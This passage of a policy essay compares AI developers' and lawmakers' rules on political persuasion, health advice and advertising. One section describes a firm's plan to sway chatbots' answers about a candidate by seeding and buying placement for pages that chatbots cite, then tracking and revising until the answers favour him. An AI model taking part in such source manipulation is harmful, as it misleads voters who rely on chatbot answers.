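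OpenAI would not let anyone run the candidate's agent on its models. The version of its *Usage policies* effective from 20 November 2026 forbids political campaigning, lobbying and "demobilization" (efforts to keep people from voting). Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use OpenAI's tools to run a chatbot that talks to voters, to decide which voter gets which message, or to write separate messages for separate groups, even if a human reviews each one first.

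OpenAI justifies its ban by saying that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. In 2024 it said that it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and barred campaign applications until it knew more. Researchers have since measured AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, so the 2024 reason is now weak. The newer reason could justify a ban for much longer, because the policy names no date or event that would end the ban.

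OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets a looser rule for the models themselves. Under the October 2025 edition, a model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is broad, but it may not tailor political messages to a person or a demographic group. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is leaning towards Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him relevant facts and general arguments for the other candidate, but no persuasion designed for him. Otherwise, anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no changes on political persuasion for the August 2026 edition.

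OpenAI has also enforced a ban at the training stage. El and Zou report that when they tried to fine-tune one of its closed models on their election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job because of its subject. They take this as a sign that suppliers guard elections closely and may overlook misalignment elsewhere. The research continued because they could train open models on the same speeches, but a filter based on subject also blocks people who want to measure the harm.

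Anthropic once had a similar ban and dropped it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, instead restricts how people campaign. It forbids using deception or intimidation to suppress turnout, sending voters mass messages that conceal their artificial origin, and making misleading claims about candidates, parties, policies and voting. A campaign could apparently run the candidate's agent on Claude if the agent told the truth, disclosed that it was an AI and did not hide its sponsor. In 2025 Anthropic also announced that it would prohibit "voter and campaign targeting", but the policy's current section on democratic processes does not mention targeting.

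Anthropic comes closest to setting a distinct civic objective. According to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), training rewards Claude for giving different political views equal depth, engagement and rigour. In Anthropic's tests, a model scores poorly if it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. This objective applies when Claude answers questions as a general assistant. Claude can still write partisan campaign material when a client asks, because Anthropic considers that a legitimate request. OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to be objective by default and tests it for political bias.

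Replies can be balanced in this way and still misinform voters. Claude, for example, often got the voting rules wrong in October's tests. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have also been recommending candidates.

Google comes closer to applying one standard to every domain. The December 2024 version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids intentionally deceptive claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices, and lists them alongside fraud and scams. It has no separate ban on campaigning.

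For health, OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved in any tool that gives others tailored advice that legally requires a licence. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical advice to an individual before they receive it, but exempts general education. Under Anthropic's rule, the vaccine agent could explain how the HPV vaccine works without review. If a mother said her daughter had reacted severely to an earlier dose and asked whether another was safe, a clinician would have to review the answer first.

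For commerce, both companies mostly forbid fraud and deception. Anthropic also bans practices that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation, which is close to Satz's idea of vulnerability. An honest shampoo firm could keep R under either company's rules.

| Company | Rule | Domain | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No campaign messages at scale and no chatbots that canvass voters | Elections | Ban |
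| OpenAI | No political persuasion tailored to a person or group | Elections | Limit |
| OpenAI | A professional's involvement in advice that requires a licence | Health | Limit |
| Anthropic | Equal depth for different political views | Elections | Distinct objective |
| Anthropic | No misleading claims, hidden sponsors or disguised bots | Elections | Limit |
| Anthropic | Review of individual medical advice by a qualified person | Health | Limit |
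| OpenAI and Anthropic | No fraud or deceptive selling | Commerce | Limit |
| Google | No claims meant to deceive about democratic processes or harmful health practices | Elections and health | Limit |

Models do not always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against such rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on avoiding political manipulation and on regulated advice, two of the rules that matter most here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% against Anthropic's rules. These scores do not rank the companies, because newer models have replaced both and vaguer rules may be easier to score well on. But they are a reason for developers to test a supplier's model before relying on the supplier's policy.

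### Advertising inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system chooses ads by expected relevance, expected outcomes and advertisers' bids, and places them below the answer without changing it. So within the permitted subjects, ads for a shampoo and a holiday compete on the same terms, much as they would under R. OpenAI handles other subjects mainly by excluding or restricting them. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would carry no ads.

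OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, allow advertisements for household goods and travel, and admit selected health advertisers in the United States case by case. They ban political advertisements, including those that merely encourage people to vote. Oddly, a supplement maker can apply for approval, but a health department can't advertise vaccination, because OpenAI rejects all advertisements from government bodies, including public service announcements. On Satz's parameters, selling supplements to a frightened patient was among the worst of the five cases and the vaccine campaign was among the mildest.

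OpenAI reduces the danger to the patient in other ways, by prohibiting unsupported treatment claims and keeping advertisements out of conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. If the classifier recognises the conversation, a patient asking about chemotherapy should therefore not see an advertisement for the supplement, but the same patient could still see one the next day while planning meals.

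These rules have changed quickly. At the launch, OpenAI ruled out advertisements near "health, mental health or politics", but its current help page refers to "personal health". By August, Search Engine Journal was reporting that the advertising policy listed health insurance, supplements and hospitals among the categories OpenAI could accept, though OpenAI had not updated its February announcement to match. The policy still excluded advertisements for legal advice at that point, but by late November licensed American lawyers could buy them.

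### What the law requires

The European Union regulates political advertising mainly through disclosure. Its regulation, which has applied since October 2025, requires a label that names the sponsor and the election concerned, but does not require the message to be true. Anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online needs the person's explicit consent for that purpose, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity. Meta blamed the regulation for its withdrawal from the EU political advertising market. The definition of political advertising covers paid messages spread by any means, so it would probably include the candidate's agent.

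The EU's AI Act also singles out elections, listing AI meant to influence their outcome or how people vote as high-risk. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that organises a campaign. OpenAI draws a similar line between internal work and contact with voters, but it bans the contact, while the Act only imposes duties on it, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's high-risk list has no matching entry for systems that influence purchases or persuade parents to vaccinate. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will therefore come too late for the French presidential election in spring 2027.

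One part of the Act has applied in every domain since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An agent that talked a patient out of chemotherapy could break this rule, but one that oversold a shampoo probably would not, because the harm is too small.

American law is strictest about commercial claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a seller whose claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, even if the seller didn't mean to deceive. It also expects advertisers to have evidence before they make a claim, and scientific evidence if the claim concerns health. No federal agency applies similar rules to candidates' claims, and broadcasters may not censor a candidate's own advertisements. Britain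 has a similar gap, because its Advertising Standards Authority regulates commercial advertisements but not those whose main purpose is to influence voters.

Rules on medicines go further than a duty not to mislead. The EU bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, except in manufacturers' vaccination campaigns approved by the authorities. Advertisements for other medicines must encourage rational use and present the medicines objectively and without exaggeration. The duty to encourage rational use resembles a separate objective, since it gives the advertisement a purpose other than selling. The United States allows advertisements for prescription drugs but requires them to balance the benefits against the risks.

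| Law | Domain | Effect | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU political advertising regulation | Elections | Labels, and consent to targeting | Limit |
| AI Act, high-risk list | Elections | Risk management and human oversight from December 2027 | Limit |
| AI Act, rule on manipulation | All | No manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Limit, though the Act calls it a prohibition |
| US law on deceptive trade | Commerce, including health products | No misleading claims | Limit |
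| EU law on prescription medicines | Health | No advertising to the public, apart from approved vaccination campaigns | Ban |
| EU law on other medicines | Health | Advertising must encourage rational use | Partly a distinct objective |
| US law on vote buying | Elections | A crime to pay people to vote or to stay home | Ban |

### Why the law is stricter with sellers

In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the US Supreme Court gave two reasons for the difference. Sellers can check claims about their own products more easily than a journalist or a politician can check most political claims. They also depend on advertising for their profits, so rules against deception are unlikely to deter them from advertising. The Court has since held that misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. Punishing false political statements raises a further problem because the government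 would be judging its own critics. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false statements in campaigns. Such laws exist elsewhere, including South Australia, which forbids misleading statements of fact in election advertisements.

The argument about checking is weak when the speaker is an AI agent. The agent can look up how a rival candidate voted on fuel tax as easily as what a shampoo contains, though no one can check a forecast of what the rival will do. The argument about governments judging their critics is much stronger, but it doesn't apply to a developer's own rules unless a few companies supply most agents. So the law's leniency gives most developers no reason to make their own rules lenient.

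### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

Agents much like the candidate's were in use by the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that used AI agents to text with voters. The campaigns supplied approved material and instructions, and an agent could hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters cared about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". He called the choice probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, but saw the texts as another way to make people feel that he was listening.

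Some suppliers trained the bots to sound like the candidate. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the bots also gathered data on what each voter wanted, which campaigns could use to shape later messages. Aaron Sheeks, who runs the AI platform Akillion, said many of his clients were running for office. Others in the political texting business thought such messages were annoying and limited, and that AI would not improve them. Nobody has yet shown how many votes these conversations won.

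Despite OpenAI's ban, 39 congressional candidates had disclosed paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). A subscription alone doesn't prove a breach, since OpenAI allows campaigns to use its tools for internal work. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a campaign is drafting a speech, which is allowed, or mass-producing tailored messages.

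Other firms tried to influence voters through the chatbots that voters already used. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes a presentation Reuters saw that was written for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm Visigent proposed to create hundreds of policy pages, buy placements on websites that chatbots often cite, track the chatbots' answers, and keep changing the content until the answers reflected his platform. The campaign did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether it accepted the plan. Fees in this business range from hundreds of dollars a month to tens of thousands, and Reuters found that some depend on how often chatbots mention the candidate. Such a fee works like R, except that it rewards the firm for chatbots' answers instead of voters' actions.

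Usage policies can do little about this. Anthropic forbids people to use Claude to plant material in AI systems' sources that misrepresents where it came from. But a firm can write the pages without Claude, and the rule doesn't cover pages that a campaign openly publishes as its own. An even-handed assistant could then give two candidates equal space while taking nearly all its material from one of them. According to Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship, about a quarter of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. A developer could let its assistant cite a campaign's pages for what a candidate promises, but never as evidence that the candidate is the better choice.

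### When a company sets civic norms

A few companies thus decide whether a campaign may send a chatbot to canvass voters, what counts as political, and what a balanced answer about a candidate looks like. Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024) have a theory of why this kind of power is troubling. In *Sphere transgressions*, they add a digital sphere, whose main good is digital products and expertise, to the ones in Walzer's theory. They accept that a company may fairly get ahead there by being good at its work, but note that technology companies have also used unfair methods.

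The injustice begins when hospitals, schools and governments come to depend on a company's digital expertise. The company then gains influence over other spheres, such as medicine, education or politics, without having earned it by understanding patients, pupils or citizens, and without answering to them as a public body would. Stevens and colleagues call this a sphere transgression. Their examples include the contact-tracing system that Google and Apple built during the COVID-19 pandemic, which protected privacy well but also gave both companies a part in managing public health.

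A company can commit a transgression without making money from it. Sharon (2021), in *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, criticises the common view that the only danger is the market's intrusion into medicine. Technology companies defend their health projects by talking about empowering patients, handling data expertly and doing social good, and they rarely appeal to market values. Apple's executives, for example, speak of "democratizing" medical information. Sharon does not take such statements at face value, but she thinks critics who treat them only as a cover for profit will miss the other values companies bring into medicine.

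This applies to civic norms. People object to R in elections partly because it lets a client turn money into political power. When a company tries to protect politics from outside power by writing its own idea of fair campaigning into a widely used model, it gains such power itself through its skill at software. OpenAI gives up revenue when it refuses campaigns, and its motives may be good, but no electorate gave it the authority to decide how candidates may address voters.

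A company can't leave politics alone, so the theory does not imply that it should. If it trained the candidate's agent on R, it would also be deciding how candidates address voters. As Stevens and colleagues describe Walzer's view, people may fairly gain political power through their capacity to persuade. A company that rents out persuasive agents is selling that capacity, and selling it could disturb politics more than refusing to. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether the digital is a separate sphere, since software is used in all the others, but they defend the idea as a useful way to notice risks.

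The seriousness of the transgression depends on how easily a campaign can switch to another AI supplier. In the 2026 midterms, a campaign that OpenAI turned away could consider Anthropic, an open model or a specialist supplier. These alternatives limit OpenAI's power over politics but make its ban easy to evade. A ban enforced by every supplier would work much better, but it would give the companies far more power.

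Other fields can also influence technology companies. In the same collection of articles, the legal scholar Pietro Ortolani calls it "counter-transgression" when legal expertise enters a technology company, as with Facebook's Oversight Board. Voting information in ChatGPT is a modest example from politics. Democracy Works compiles it with state and local election officials, whom OpenAI treats as the authority on voting rules.

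### Who should draw the lines

A company can act quickly and can test things that nobody else can, including a legislature working by itself. Before releasing two models in 2026, Anthropic checked whether they could run an influence campaign without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with the safeguards on, but both models completed more than half with the safeguards off.

But a company can also loosen its rules whenever it likes. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated persuasion as a core risk in its safety framework. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Companies can also make private exceptions. OpenAI's policy allows them for approved partners, and Anthropic's allows it to adapt its restrictions in contracts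 with some government customers. If a ruling party could get an exception that its challengers could not, a rule meant to protect elections would favour the incumbent.

Legislators have an authority that companies lack, since voters can remove them. They also have a stake in the result, because every rule on campaigning affects their own next campaign. Legislation is slow, as the AI Act's postponement shows, and companies may respond by leaving, as Meta did. Companies may also support only the laws that suit them. OpenAI backs two American bills, one against deceptive AI content about federal candidates and one on guidelines for election offices. As OpenAI describes them, neither would restrict an agent that persuades voters honestly. Laws on data and competition may miss the problem altogether. Sharon and the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert argue that recent EU proposals do not address companies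 reshaping a public sector to suit their interests, or the public sector's growing dependence on them.

Professional bodies know their domain best, so it makes sense for medical rules to depend on clinicians. But a profession may also use its rules to protect its members' income. In 1979 the FTC ordered the American Medical Association to stop restricting doctors' advertising because the restrictions reduced competition. Politics has no equivalent of the medical profession. Political consultants may come closest, and their American association condemned deceptive deepfakes in 2023. But they earn their living by winning elections, so they would be poor judges of how much persuasion is too much.

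Consulting the public might give a company's civic norms some of the legitimacy they lack. OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules, and said it wanted to consider much broader input in future. A random sample of 1,000 would measure the size of a majority to within about three percentage points. For views within a minority that makes up 5% of the sample, or 50 people, the margin would be about 14 points, so a company could easily misjudge the views of people whom a civic rule might silence. The company also chooses the questions and can ignore the answers.

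None of these should decide everything. Legislators are best placed to require disclosure, punish bribery and lies about how to vote, and make campaigns publish what their agents say. These rules apply to every supplier and leave candidates free to argue for what they like. Medical regulators and clinicians should decide who is suitable for a treatment and what counts as evidence that it works. Consultation suits questions the law doesn't cover, such as what a balanced answer should contain, if the company publishes the questions and reports both minority and majority views.

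The company still chooses what its agent maximises, because no law or profession sets that objective for elections. It can make this power easier to challenge by publishing the civic objective with its reasons, granting any exception publicly and on equal terms to every party, and letting campaigns appeal to someone outside the company. Brennen and Perault's advice to announce changes six months before an election applies here too. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* took effect 17 days after the midterms, so the terms did not change mid-campaign, but OpenAI had announced them only a month earlier.
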